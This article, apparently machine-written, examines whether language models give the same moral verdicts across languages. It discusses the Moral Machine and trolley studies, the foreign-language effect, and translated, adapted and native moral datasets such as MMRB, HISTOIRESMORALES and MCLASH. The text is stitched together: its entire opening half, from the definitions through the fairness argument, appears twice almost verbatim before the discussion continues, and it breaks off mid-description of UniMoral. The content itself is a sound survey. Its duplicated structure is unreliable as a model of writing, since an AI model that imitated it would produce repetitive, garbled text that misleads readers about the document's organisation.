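# Cross-lingual consistency of language models' moral judgements after fine-tuning

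## What agreement between languages means and when it is wanted

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them moral questions in many languages. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same verdict on the same case when only the language changes. The verdict is the final answer (acceptable, not acceptable or ambiguous), not including any reasons the model gives.

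*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives an example of a model whose moral judgement changed with the language of the prompt. Wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the ultimatum when given the dilemma in English but supported the parents when given a standard Chinese translation.

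Both versions describe the same family, so either the model has made a mistake in one of the languages, or it has learned that Chinese speakers tend to see such a demand differently and has adjusted its answer to match. Anyone who wants to remove the difference through training needs to know which explanation is right, because a difference that accurately reflects how the model's Chinese users would answer is worth keeping.

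### Where a model's verdicts come from

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. The program repeats this over a large part of the public internet and a great many books. At this stage, the model encounters approval and condemnation in novels, sermons, court reports and forum arguments, rather than being given a list of moral rules.

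The text models are trained on is spread very unevenly across languages. English usually has the largest share, a few dozen other languages have a decent amount (the high-resource languages), and most of the world's languages have almost none (the low-resource languages). A model may therefore misread a case in a low-resource language. Its moral opinions also come mostly from the people who write the most. In *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) cite a growing number of studies in which models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They add that nearly all of this evidence comes from questions in English.

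A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to make it answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on example inputs paired with the outputs they want. For moral judgement, an example might be a short case followed by a verdict and a reason. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example has a question and two answers, one of which someone has marked as better. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. DPO suits questions where people find it hard to write the ideal answer but easy to choose between two.

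Neither method by itself makes a model's moral judgements agree across languages. A model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so what it learns in English can carry over to Chinese, but researchers have to measure how much carries over.

### Consistency, accuracy and cultural fit

Studies in this field report scores for three different properties that are easily confused. Consistency is how closely a model's verdicts agree across languages. Accuracy is how closely its verdicts match a dataset's labels, which are the answers the dataset's makers recorded as correct. Cultural fit is how closely its verdicts in a language match the judgements of people who speak that language.

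The verdicts below are invented. "Yes" means acceptable and "no" means not acceptable. The English verdict comes before the slash and the Chinese verdict after it. The dataset uses one label per case for both languages.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Consistency | Accuracy | Cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset label | yes | yes | no | no | | | |
| Most speakers | yes / no | no / yes | yes / yes | no / no | | | |
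| Model A | no / no | no / no | no / no | yes / yes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Model B | no / yes | yes / no | no / no | no / no | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Model C | yes / no | no / yes | yes / yes | no / no | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Model A never changes its verdict with the language, and it is mostly wrong by anybody's standard. Model C matches the speakers of both languages every time, and for that very reason it disagrees with itself on half the cases. Model B is the one to watch for. It scores 75% in English and 75% in Chinese, so a table of accuracies would show no gap between the languages at all, yet its mistakes fall on different cases and half its verdicts flip. (With one shared set of labels, perfect accuracy would force perfect consistency. No real model gets there.)

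Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, surveyed 45 datasets and recommend consistency as a measure, partly because it can be checked without first deciding which answer is right. They mainly mean consistency across paraphrases, but a translation is a kind of paraphrase that changes the text more. They also cite earlier work on paraphrased questions which suggests that accuracy can't stand in for consistency. Most papers still use the term "accuracy", but where the labels come from ordinary people, they prefer "agreement", because such a label records what some people thought about a case and doesn't prove them right.

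### How much people differ

If people everywhere gave the same answers, cultural fit and consistency would never conflict. Their answers do differ, but in more complicated ways than a contrast between "English values" and "Chinese values" suggests.

The largest body of evidence comes from an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked players which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each session had 13 such dilemmas, built around nine factors such as age, number of people, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The game ran in ten languages and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points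 higher than an old character's.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their pattern of preferences and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The clusters differ largely in how much weight they give to the same considerations. Players in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, favoured the young much less than others did, while players in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin America plus countries with some French influence, favoured them more. Players chose to take part, so the data do not represent whole populations, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, the more a country's players differed from Americans, the more that country tended to differ from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that the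 game measured more than noise. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), a later survey in Britain and Japan, found a much stronger wish among Japanese respondents to put pedestrians first and interpreted this as consistent with the Moral Machine.

The same group then studied the classic trolley problem, in which one person's death can save five. In Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, 70,000 people judged three versions. Averaged over countries, 81% would divert the trolley onto a side track where it kills one worker, 72% would do so when that worker's body is what stops the trolley, and 51% would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Support followed that order in all 42 countries, but its level varied, with people in China and Japan much less willing to sacrifice anyone than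 people in the United States. The researchers warn that these countries are near the ends of their regions' ranges, so a US–China comparison probably exaggerates the gap between East and West. The same warning applies to research on language models, which often compares English and Chinese.

When a population splits almost evenly, as in the 51% case, the "local verdict" could easily have gone the other way, and a model that matches it agrees with only about half the population.

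Language can also change people's answers without any change of culture. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel, randomly assigned to read it in their native language or in a foreign one they had learned later. Of those who read it in their native language, 20% would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in the foreign language. In a second experiment, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English who knew the other language, the figures were 18% in the native language and 44% in the foreign one. Language made almost no difference in the side-track version (81% and 80%).

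Each person answered in only one language, so these figures compare groups rather than one person's answers in two languages. In the second experiment, the effect came from the language being foreign. English speakers were more willing to push the man in Spanish (40%, against 18% in English), and Spanish speakers were more willing in English (47%, against 19% in Spanish). This crossed design rules out the obvious cultural explanation, that Spanish brings "Spanish" values with it, because Spanish would then have shifted both groups the same way.

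Later studies still find this effect, but a smaller one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled 97 results from 9,672 people and found an average shift of 0.23 standard deviations towards sacrificing one person to save more. The shift was 0.32 for dilemmas with direct physical contact, such as the footbridge, but they found no reliable effect for dilemmas without contact or for everyday moral cases. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, also confirm the effect for footbridge dilemmas. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of the field, cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for contact dilemmas fell below the usual threshold for "small".

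Researchers disagree about the cause. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that it dulled emotions in both the trolley and footbridge dilemmas but changed judgements only in the footbridge dilemma. They suggest that people have poorer access to social and moral norms in a foreign language. Researchers also disagree about whether fluency matters. Stankovic and colleagues found that more fluent speakers made fewer sacrificial choices, whereas Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found that the similarity of the two languages made a difference but fluency did not.

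Zhu and colleagues found no foreign-language effect in people's judgements of everyday moral cases, and the paternity test is one such case. Similar inconsistency in people is therefore a weak excuse for a model whose judgement of the paternity test changes with the language.

### Should the verdicts agree?

The argument for equal verdicts is partly about fairness. Two people with the same problem shouldn't get opposite advice because one of them typed in Chinese, and a bilingual user shouldn't be able to get permission for something by switching languages. Costa and colleagues assume the same about people, that their answer to a dilemma shouldn't depend on the language as long as they understand the question. The argument also has a philosophical version. *The Relativistic Car* (2021), an article on the ethics of self-driving vehicles, describes a case where most people in one culture think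 an act is right and most in another think it is wrong. A universalist has to say that the act is right for both or wrong for both, while a relativist has to say that it is right for members of the first culture and wrong for members of the second.

The other part of the argument is about safety and doesn't depend on universalism. Li and colleagues point out that safety evaluations assume that a model that handles a scenario correctly in English will also handle its translation correctly, and they call this assumption dangerous. If the assumption is false, you can learn little from an English test about how the model will behave in other languages. I find no good reply to this in the literature on cultural difference, because a developer who wants verdicts to vary still has to know where they vary.

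## What agreement between languages means and when it is wanted

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them moral questions in many languages. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same verdict on the same case when only the language changes. The verdict is the final answer (acceptable, not acceptable or ambiguous), excluding any reasons the model gives.

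*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives an example of inconsistent moral judgements across languages. Wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents' ultimatum when given the story in English but supported the parents when given a standard Chinese translation.

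Both versions describe the same family. The difference in answers therefore means either that the model is wrong in one of the languages, or that it has learned that Chinese speakers tend to see such a demand differently and answers accordingly. Anyone who wants to train the difference away needs to know which, because a difference that matches how Chinese users would answer is worth keeping.

### Where a model's verdicts come from

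In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable, and repeats this over a vast collection of web pages and books. The model picks up patterns of moral approval and condemnation from the novels, sermons, court reports and forum arguments in this collection, without being given a list of moral rules.

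Training text is spread very unevenly across languages. English usually has the largest share, some other "high-resource" languages have a decent amount, and most of the world's languages, called "low-resource", have next to nothing. A model may therefore misread a case in a low-resource language. It also picks up its moral opinions mostly from the people who write the most. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) points to a growing literature in which models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. It adds that nearly all of this evidence comes from questions in English.

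A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to make it answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example inputs paired with the outputs they want. For moral judgement, an example might be a short case followed by a verdict and a reason. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example is a question with two answers, one of which somebody has marked as better, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. DPO suits questions where people find it hard to write the ideal answer but easy to choose between two.

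Neither method by itself makes a model's judgements agree across languages. The model uses the same parameters for every language, so what it learns from training in English can carry over to Chinese, but researchers have to measure how much.

### Consistency, accuracy and cultural fit

Studies in this field measure three properties that are easy to confuse. Consistency is how well a model's verdicts in different languages agree with each other. Accuracy is how well its verdicts match a dataset's labels, the answers that the dataset's makers recorded as correct. Cultural fit is how well its verdicts in a language match the judgements of people who speak that language.

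The verdicts below are invented. "Yes" means acceptable and "no" means not acceptable. The English verdict comes before the slash and the Chinese verdict after it. The dataset has one label per case, used for both languages.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Consistency | Accuracy | Cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset label | yes | yes | no | no | | | |
| Most speakers | yes / no | no / yes | yes / yes | no / no | | | |
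| Model A | no / no | no / no | no / no | yes / yes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Model B | no / yes | yes / no | no / no | no / no | 2 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Model C | yes / no | no / yes | yes / yes | no / no | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Model A never changes its verdict with the language, and it is mostly wrong by anybody's standard. Model C matches the speakers of both languages every time, and for that very reason it disagrees with itself on half the cases. Model B is the easiest to misjudge. It scores 75% in English and 75% in Chinese, so a list of accuracies would show no gap between the languages at all, yet its mistakes fall on different cases and half its verdicts flip. (With one shared set of labels, perfect accuracy would force perfect consistency. Anything short of perfect leaves room for flips.)

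*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 datasets and recommends measuring consistency, partly because one can check whether a model's answers agree with each other without first deciding which answer is right. The recommendation mainly concerns paraphrases, but a translation is a more distant kind of paraphrase. The paper also cites earlier work on paraphrased questions which suggests that accuracy can't stand in for consistency. Where labels come from human judgements, it prefers the word "agreement" to "accuracy", since such labels record what some people thought about a case, which isn't necessarily right.

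### How much people differ

Cultural fit and consistency can conflict because people in different places give different answers to moral questions. These differences are not as simple as a contrast between "English values" and "Chinese values" suggests.

The largest body of evidence comes from an online game. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, showed players a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them which of two groups it should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied in nine factors, including age, number of people, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The game ran in ten languages and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised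 a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by their pattern of preferences: Western, Eastern and Southern. The clusters differ largely in how much weight players gave to the same considerations. Players in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, favoured the young much less than others did, while players in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin America plus places with some French influence, favoured them more. The researchers acknowledge that players were self-selected, so the data may not represent whole populations. Still, the countries whose players differed most from Americans also tended to be those furthest from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll (a correlation of 0.49), which suggests that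 the game measured more than noise. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), a later survey in Britain and Japan, found a much stronger wish among Japanese respondents to put pedestrians first, and interprets this as consistent with the Moral Machine.

The same group then studied the classic trolley problem, in which one person's death can save five. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people to judge three versions. Averaged over countries, 81% would divert the trolley onto a side track where it kills one worker, 72% would do so when that worker's body is what stops the trolley, and 51% would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the level of support varied. People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice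 anyone than people in the United States. The researchers warn that these countries are near the ends of their regions' ranges, so a US–China comparison may exaggerate the gap between East and West. A model test that uses only English and Chinese may exaggerate it in the same way.

When only 51% of a population holds the majority view, the "local verdict" could almost as easily have gone the other way, and a model that matches it still differs from nearly half the population.

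Language can also change people's answers without any change of culture. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel, randomly assigned to read it in their native language or in a foreign language they had learned later. In their native language, 20% would push the man, compared with 33% in the foreign language. In a second experiment, with 725 native Spanish speakers who knew English and native English speakers who knew Spanish, the figures were 18% and 44%. Language made no difference in the side-track version (81% and 80%).

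Each person answered in only one language, so these figures compare groups, not one person's answers in two languages. In the second experiment, the effect came from using a foreign language. English speakers were more willing to push the man in Spanish (40%, against 18% in English), and Spanish speakers were more willing in English (47%, against 19% in Spanish). This is strong evidence against a cultural explanation, because if Spanish brought "Spanish" values with it, it should have shifted both groups in the same direction.

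Later work has found a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 97 results from 9,672 people and found an average shift of 0.23 standard deviations towards sacrificing one person to save more. The shift was 0.32 for personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, but there was no reliable effect for impersonal ones, such as the side track, or for everyday moral cases. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) also confirms the effect for footbridge dilemmas, but *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas fell below the usual threshold for "small".

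Researchers disagree about what causes the foreign-language effect. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that it dulled emotions in both the side-track and footbridge dilemmas but changed judgements only in the footbridge dilemma. They suggest that people have poorer access to social and moral norms in a foreign language. Researchers also disagree about the role of fluency. Stankovic and colleagues found that more fluent speakers made fewer sacrificial choices, whereas Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found that the effect depended on how similar the two languages were, not on fluency.

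Zhu and colleagues found no foreign-language effect in people's judgements of everyday moral cases, and this null result is the useful one for language models. The paternity test is such a case, so if a model's judgement of it changes with the language, saying that people's judgements do the same is a weak excuse.

### Should the verdicts agree?

The argument for equal verdicts is partly about fairness. Two people with the same problem shouldn't get opposite advice because one of them typed in Chinese, and a bilingual user shouldn't be able to get a more permissive answer by switching languages. Costa and colleagues assume that people's answers to a dilemma shouldn't depend on the language, as long as they understand the question. The argument also has a philosophical version. *The Relativistic Car* (2021), an article on the ethics of self-driving vehicles, sets out what follows when most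 people in one culture think an act right and most in another think it wrong. A universalist has to hold that the act is right for both or wrong for both, while a relativist has to hold that it is right for members of the first culture and wrong for members of the second.

The rest of the argument is about safety and doesn't depend on universalism. Li and colleagues point out that current safety evaluations assume a model that handles a scenario correctly in English will also handle its translation correctly, and they call this assumption dangerous. If the assumption is false, a developer can learn little from an English test about how the model will respond to users in other languages. Developers need to know where verdicts differ between languages even if they want some variation.

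A model's verdicts can agree across languages and still be equally bad in all of them, as with Model A. The easiest way to make verdicts agree is to apply the English one in every other language, and training for agreement can make a model lose its local answers.

The argument for letting a model's moral judgements vary by language starts from the lack of an agreed set of correct answers to moral questions. Vicario and colleagues accept that a model should give the same answer in every language when outside evidence can settle the question. When a judgement depends on culture, they write, one would intuitively expect the model to draw on the outlook of the people who wrote the texts in that language. A model that departs from that outlook could sway public opinion, polarise debate or change how acceptable people find the technology. Awad and colleagues make a similar practical point about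 self-driving cars, which people must be willing to buy and to tolerate on the roads, although public opinion need not ultimately determine policy.

Vicario and colleagues tested whether a model's answers change with the language to match the views of people who speak it, and found that they do so only partly. They took 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, such as whether tax cheating, divorce or euthanasia can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini each question ten times in the languages of the surveys, and combined the averages into a score for each country. The answers varied with the language, but they matched survey respondents best for English-speaking and Western European countries and less well elsewhere. The gap between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries and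 others was also smaller than in the surveys. The study tested one small model of an older generation, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

The breakdown by topic is more interesting than the average. On fare dodging, bribes and tax cheating the model condemned nearly everything in nearly every language, more harshly than people do, which is consistency with a poor cultural fit. On political violence it went the other way. Survey respondents reject it almost everywhere, yet the model's scores scattered, with many countries landing near the middle of the scale. Nobody can defend that as respect for local opinion, because local opinion hardly varies. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, people differ a great deal between countries and the model's answers bunched around the WEIRD range. (The paper is unclear about the direction of the error. The authors describe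 the model as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries, but also as clustering at WEIRD values, which are the more accepting ones.)

Even perfect cultural fit would leave a harder problem, because where most respondents think homosexuality is never justifiable, the model would tell a gay user the same.

There is good reason to divide cases by type, with the same verdict in every language where the harm is serious and local verdicts where custom can reasonably decide. Vicario and colleagues start from a similar division, holding that whether consistency counts as robustness or distortion depends on the domain. Clausen and colleagues describe proposals for a hybrid in which human judgement counts, but only within limits set by ethical principles. However, people disagree about where to draw the line. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed banning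 any distinction by age in unavoidable accidents. Awad and colleagues note that the Moral Machine's players strongly favoured making that distinction.

### A language is not a culture

Matching a verdict to local opinion also requires knowing where the question comes from, and its language is a poor guide to that. In the survey data that Vicario and colleagues used, twelve countries and territories answered entirely in Spanish, including Mexico, Puerto Rico, Chile and Argentina. Because the researchers calculate each country's model score from language scores, all twelve get the same score, however their people answered the survey. Seven countries, including Morocco and Iraq, likewise share a score based on Arabic. A moral question in English may well come from Kenya or Nigeria, where 86% and 55% of the questionnaires, respectively, were in English.

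The Moral Machine clusters also separate countries that share a language. Awad and colleagues found Spain in the Western cluster, next to Portugal, and Spanish-speaking Latin America in the Southern one. France was also in the Southern cluster, while Canada, where about a quarter of the survey questionnaires were in French, was in the Western cluster with the rest of North America. The same clusters appeared among players who used only the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so the wording in each language can't have produced them.

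*The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals*, a dissertation, pooled 63 samples with 6,693 bilinguals who did culturally relevant tasks in one language or the other, and found an average difference of 0.27 standard deviations between languages. The effect is real but small, which fits treating language as a hint about someone's cultural background. Clausen and colleagues praise some recent Arabic datasets on other topics for recruiting annotators from different regions and dialects, but know of no comparable dataset for moral judgement.

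The paternity case illustrates a further problem. The language of a question is at most evidence about the person asking, not about where the people in the story live.

### Sorting the cases

A developer who wants to train for consistency has to decide what the target is in each case. The evidence above suggests asking these questions in order.

1. **Does the answer depend on local facts, such as what the law requires or what parents are expected to provide?** If so, the case must state the community. Once it does, verdicts should agree across languages, because the language no longer adds any information about the place.
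2. **Do people in the relevant communities lean the same way?** If they do, as on political violence, verdicts should agree, and any flip is an error. If every community is split nearly evenly, "ambiguous" is the right target in every language.
3. **Where communities disagree, would one of the verdicts approve serious harm to someone, or deny them a protection that others have?** Then verdicts should also agree. No survey can make this choice, so whoever makes it should write down the reason.
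4. **Does the language point to one community?** For the cases still left, verdicts may differ if it does, as with Japanese or Icelandic, and if the difference runs the same way as the difference between the people. With Spanish, Arabic, French or English it usually doesn't, and the user's community must be stated.

The paternity case stops at the first question because the story doesn't say where the family lives. What grandparents owe an unborn child, and what they may ask in return, depends on local law and custom. Without that information, "ambiguous" in both languages is easier to defend than condemnation in one and support in the other.

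## Choosing and building the moral texts

A fine-tuning example consists of a case and a verdict, which can come from different people. For example, an American may write a story and other Americans may judge it, and then a program may translate the story into Hindi and keep the original verdict. Training moves the model towards the judgements of the people who gave the verdicts, whatever language the cases are in, so anyone choosing texts needs to know who labelled them.

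Developers can draw on four kinds of material. Translated datasets contain literal translations of existing cases and keep the original labels. Adapted datasets contain cases rewritten to suit another country, usually with the original labels. In native datasets, speakers of the language supply at least the labels. Survey-derived material is based on people's answers to pollsters.

### Translated cases and their English labels

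*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multilingual Moral Reasoning Benchmark (MMRB), which has 2,170 scenarios across English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. The sentence-length scenarios come from ETHICS, a large English benchmark covering justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. The paragraph-length scenarios are ETHICS items that a language model expanded with more context. The document-length scenarios are dilemmas with explicit moral principles from three schools of ethics and three possible answers.

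In the duty part of ETHICS, an item is a request followed by an excuse, and the label records whether the excuse is reasonable. In an invented example, the request is to feed the neighbours' cat, and the excuse "But they took the cat with them" is reasonable.

A DeepSeek model translated the scenarios, bilingual annotators checked the translations, and the researchers used Google Translate to look for inconsistencies. They also removed scenarios with conflicting or ambiguous moral content. This makes it safer to reuse the labels, because a case that nobody disputes in English is less likely to be disputed in Vietnamese, but it also removes many of the cases on which communities would differ. The paper describes no step in which Vietnamese or Indonesian speakers gave their own moral verdicts.

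Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, translated a smaller English dataset, MoralExceptQA, into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Its 148 scenarios ask whether someone may break a rule in a particular situation, such as jumping a queue in an emergency. They come from psychology experiments that recorded the share of participants who thought breaking the rule was appropriate. Farid and colleagues rounded that share to a yes or a no. A scenario where 51% of participants approved of breaking the rule therefore gets the same label, in all six languages, as one where 99% did. "Ambiguous" would be a better label for the first, but the rounding allows only yes or no.

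Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the Hindi version of one of these scenarios. The model answers "not permissible", the label is "permissible", and the training program adjusts the model to make "permissible" more likely next time. No Hindi speaker had any say in that correction. After enough corrections in every language, the model gives the English labellers' verdicts in all of them. This training makes the model's answers agree across languages, but it improves cultural fit only where Hindi speakers happen to agree with the English labellers. Farid and colleagues warn against reading the translated datasets as the moral norms of the communities that speak those languages.

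The labels can come from a language other than English. CMoralEval is a benchmark written and labelled in Chinese, with multiple-choice questions about what to do in a situation. Farid and colleagues sampled a tenth of its test data, paired each situation with either the right or the wrong action, and translated the result, producing 6,072 matching items per language. A model fine-tuned on the English version would learn Chinese labellers' verdicts in English.

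### Does moral content survive translation?

Reusing a label for a translated case makes sense only if the translation hasn't changed the case. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) tested this on about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated into Polish for about $200. Human annotators had already marked the English posts for five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a post lamenting the separation of children from their families at a border counts as care.

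Skórski first used a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and compared each post's list with that of its translation. The average similarity was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated pairs score about 0.30. A second measure, centred kernel alignment, shows whether posts with similar meanings in English also have similar meanings in Polish. The score was 0.86 out of 1.

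In a test more relevant to training, Skórski trained simple classifiers to recognise each moral concern, some on the English posts and some on the Polish ones, using the English annotators' labels for both. A classifier's AUROC score is the chance that it ranks a random post with the label above a random post without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For care on Reddit, the score was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. At the platform level, the gaps between the languages ranged from 0.001 to 0.019. The largest gap in any single collection was 0.047, for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter.

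So translation into Polish loses little of the information that a classifier needs to recover the English labels. Polish speakers might still label the posts differently, and Skórski acknowledges that none were asked to label them. The labels also record which moral concern a post raises, not whether anyone acted rightly, and a translation can keep the concern while changing how the act sounds. In one post, the writer asks whether he was wrong for "sleeping with her to break them up", and the Polish version uses a coarser verb for "sleeping with". Readers of the Polish version could easily judge him more harshly, and the classifier scores wouldn't reflect that.

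Two of the paper's other findings are weaker than they look. Claude Sonnet both produced the translations and audited about 2,000 of them, finding no problem in 94.6%, so the audit was not independent, although the paper says that a human validated the scores. Skórski also attributes the larger gap for authority to a real difference in how Polish speakers express it. The data can't show this, because the Polish posts are all translations of English ones and ordinary translation loss would explain the gap just as well.

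Results for Polish may not hold for other languages. Farid and colleagues translated an English dictionary of moral vocabulary into five languages and back, then compared the returned words with the originals. The average similarity was 0.81 for Hindi and 0.68 for Arabic. These figures aren't comparable with Skórski's, which come from a different program and from whole posts. Single words lack the context that helps a translator, and Farid and colleagues report that their translated scenarios largely kept their meaning.

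### Rewriting a case for another country

An accurate translation can still describe a place that is foreign to its readers. *HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025) adapts 12,000 short English stories for French readers. Each story has a norm, a situation, an intention, and two possible actions with their consequences. In one, the norm is that it's hurtful not to answer a parent's phone calls. Todd, renamed Tanguy in the French version, is out with friends when his parents ring. He can answer and promise to call back later, or ignore the call and go to the bar.

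The researchers improved their instructions to the translating model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, in three rounds:

1. They tried a plain request to translate on 20 stories. Five of the results didn't suit a French setting.
2. They told the model to adapt the text to French culture and to use French names. Three annotators then judged 100 stories. By majority vote, more than 90% passed on meaning, on grammar and on suitability for France, but only 83% on the handling of names.
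3. They added 15 faulty translations to the prompt, each with an annotator's explanation of what was wrong. On another 100 stories, annotators preferred the new version to the one without these examples in 80% of cases.

A sentence in which John tips an employee a dollar shows the effect. The first prompt kept John and the dollar, the second changed John to Jean, and the third changed the dollar to a euro. In the same story's immoral action, John tells the employee who has helped him to "get lost". The first two prompts produced *partir*, which only means "leave", and the third produced the rude *dégager*. This correction matters for the verdict because John's rudeness makes the action wrong.

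Leteno and colleagues left the labels unchanged because they didn't set out to adapt the morality of the stories. They asked four French annotators to check 500 norms and actions, and an entry passed if no more than one of the four objected. About 98% of the norms passed. The annotators rejected the label on 1% of the moral actions and 4.2% of the immoral ones, and split two against two on another 7.2% of the immoral ones. Most of the project's annotators were computer science students.

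The 98% means that these particular norms are mostly uncontroversial among such annotators. It doesn't measure how alike French and American morals are overall, because the annotators checked only the stories in the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset omits subjects on which the two countries strongly disagree, such as carrying weapons. Changing dollars to euros in a story also doesn't adapt the custom of tipping.

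Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, rewrote more of the story. They started from CLASH, 345 long English accounts of high-stakes decisions, and used Qwen3-32B to adapt each one for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. (They also tried GPT-4o, which mostly just translated.) They prompted Qwen to preserve the values in conflict but replace names and events that wouldn't fit the culture. Amazon, for example, could become the Korean technology company Naver. Native speakers then checked each story against a list that covered food, holidays, institutions, gestures, idioms and units, and could send it back to be redone. Finally, the researchers translated the stories back into English to catch any American companies that remained.

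The finished dataset, MCLASH, excludes stories that didn't suit a culture or that the model had adapted badly. It has 1,852 situations: 345 in English, 330 in Malay, 319 in Spanish, 317 in Korean, 277 in Hindi and 264 in Chinese. Almost a quarter of the English stories have no Chinese version, so the overall scores in English and Chinese come from different sets of cases.

MCLASH has models judge each situation from a particular character's perspective, which avoids the question of whose morals count. Each situation comes with five character descriptions with different priorities. In one English situation, off-duty firefighters in Oregon cut down 25 trees, and an ethics commission reprimands their chief for thinking that he and his crew could keep the wood. One character cares equally about ethical conduct in public service and forgiving honest mistakes. The model should answer "ambiguous"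 when asked whether punishing the chief is acceptable from that character's perspective. For a character who puts one value first, the right answer is yes or no.

Because the description determines the label, the correct answer should be the same in every language, whatever its speakers think about fire chiefs. A high score shows that a model can apply someone's stated values, but not what verdict it gives when no values are stated.

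Adaptation also makes flips harder to interpret. The MCLASH checklist allows a story about racism between Black and white people to become one about discrimination against an ethnic minority. If the verdict then changes, the cause could be either the language or the new story. A literal translation keeps the story in Oregon and changes only the language.

### Labels from speakers of the language

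In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) collected separate judgements from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Their dataset, UniMoral, began with 16 dilemmas from established psychology tests. A language model wrote variations on them, each built around a factor such as emotion, law or relationships. They added 200 Reddit dilemmas rephrased by a model, and gave every dilemma two mutually exclusive actions. They machine-translated everything from English and checked the translations by hand.

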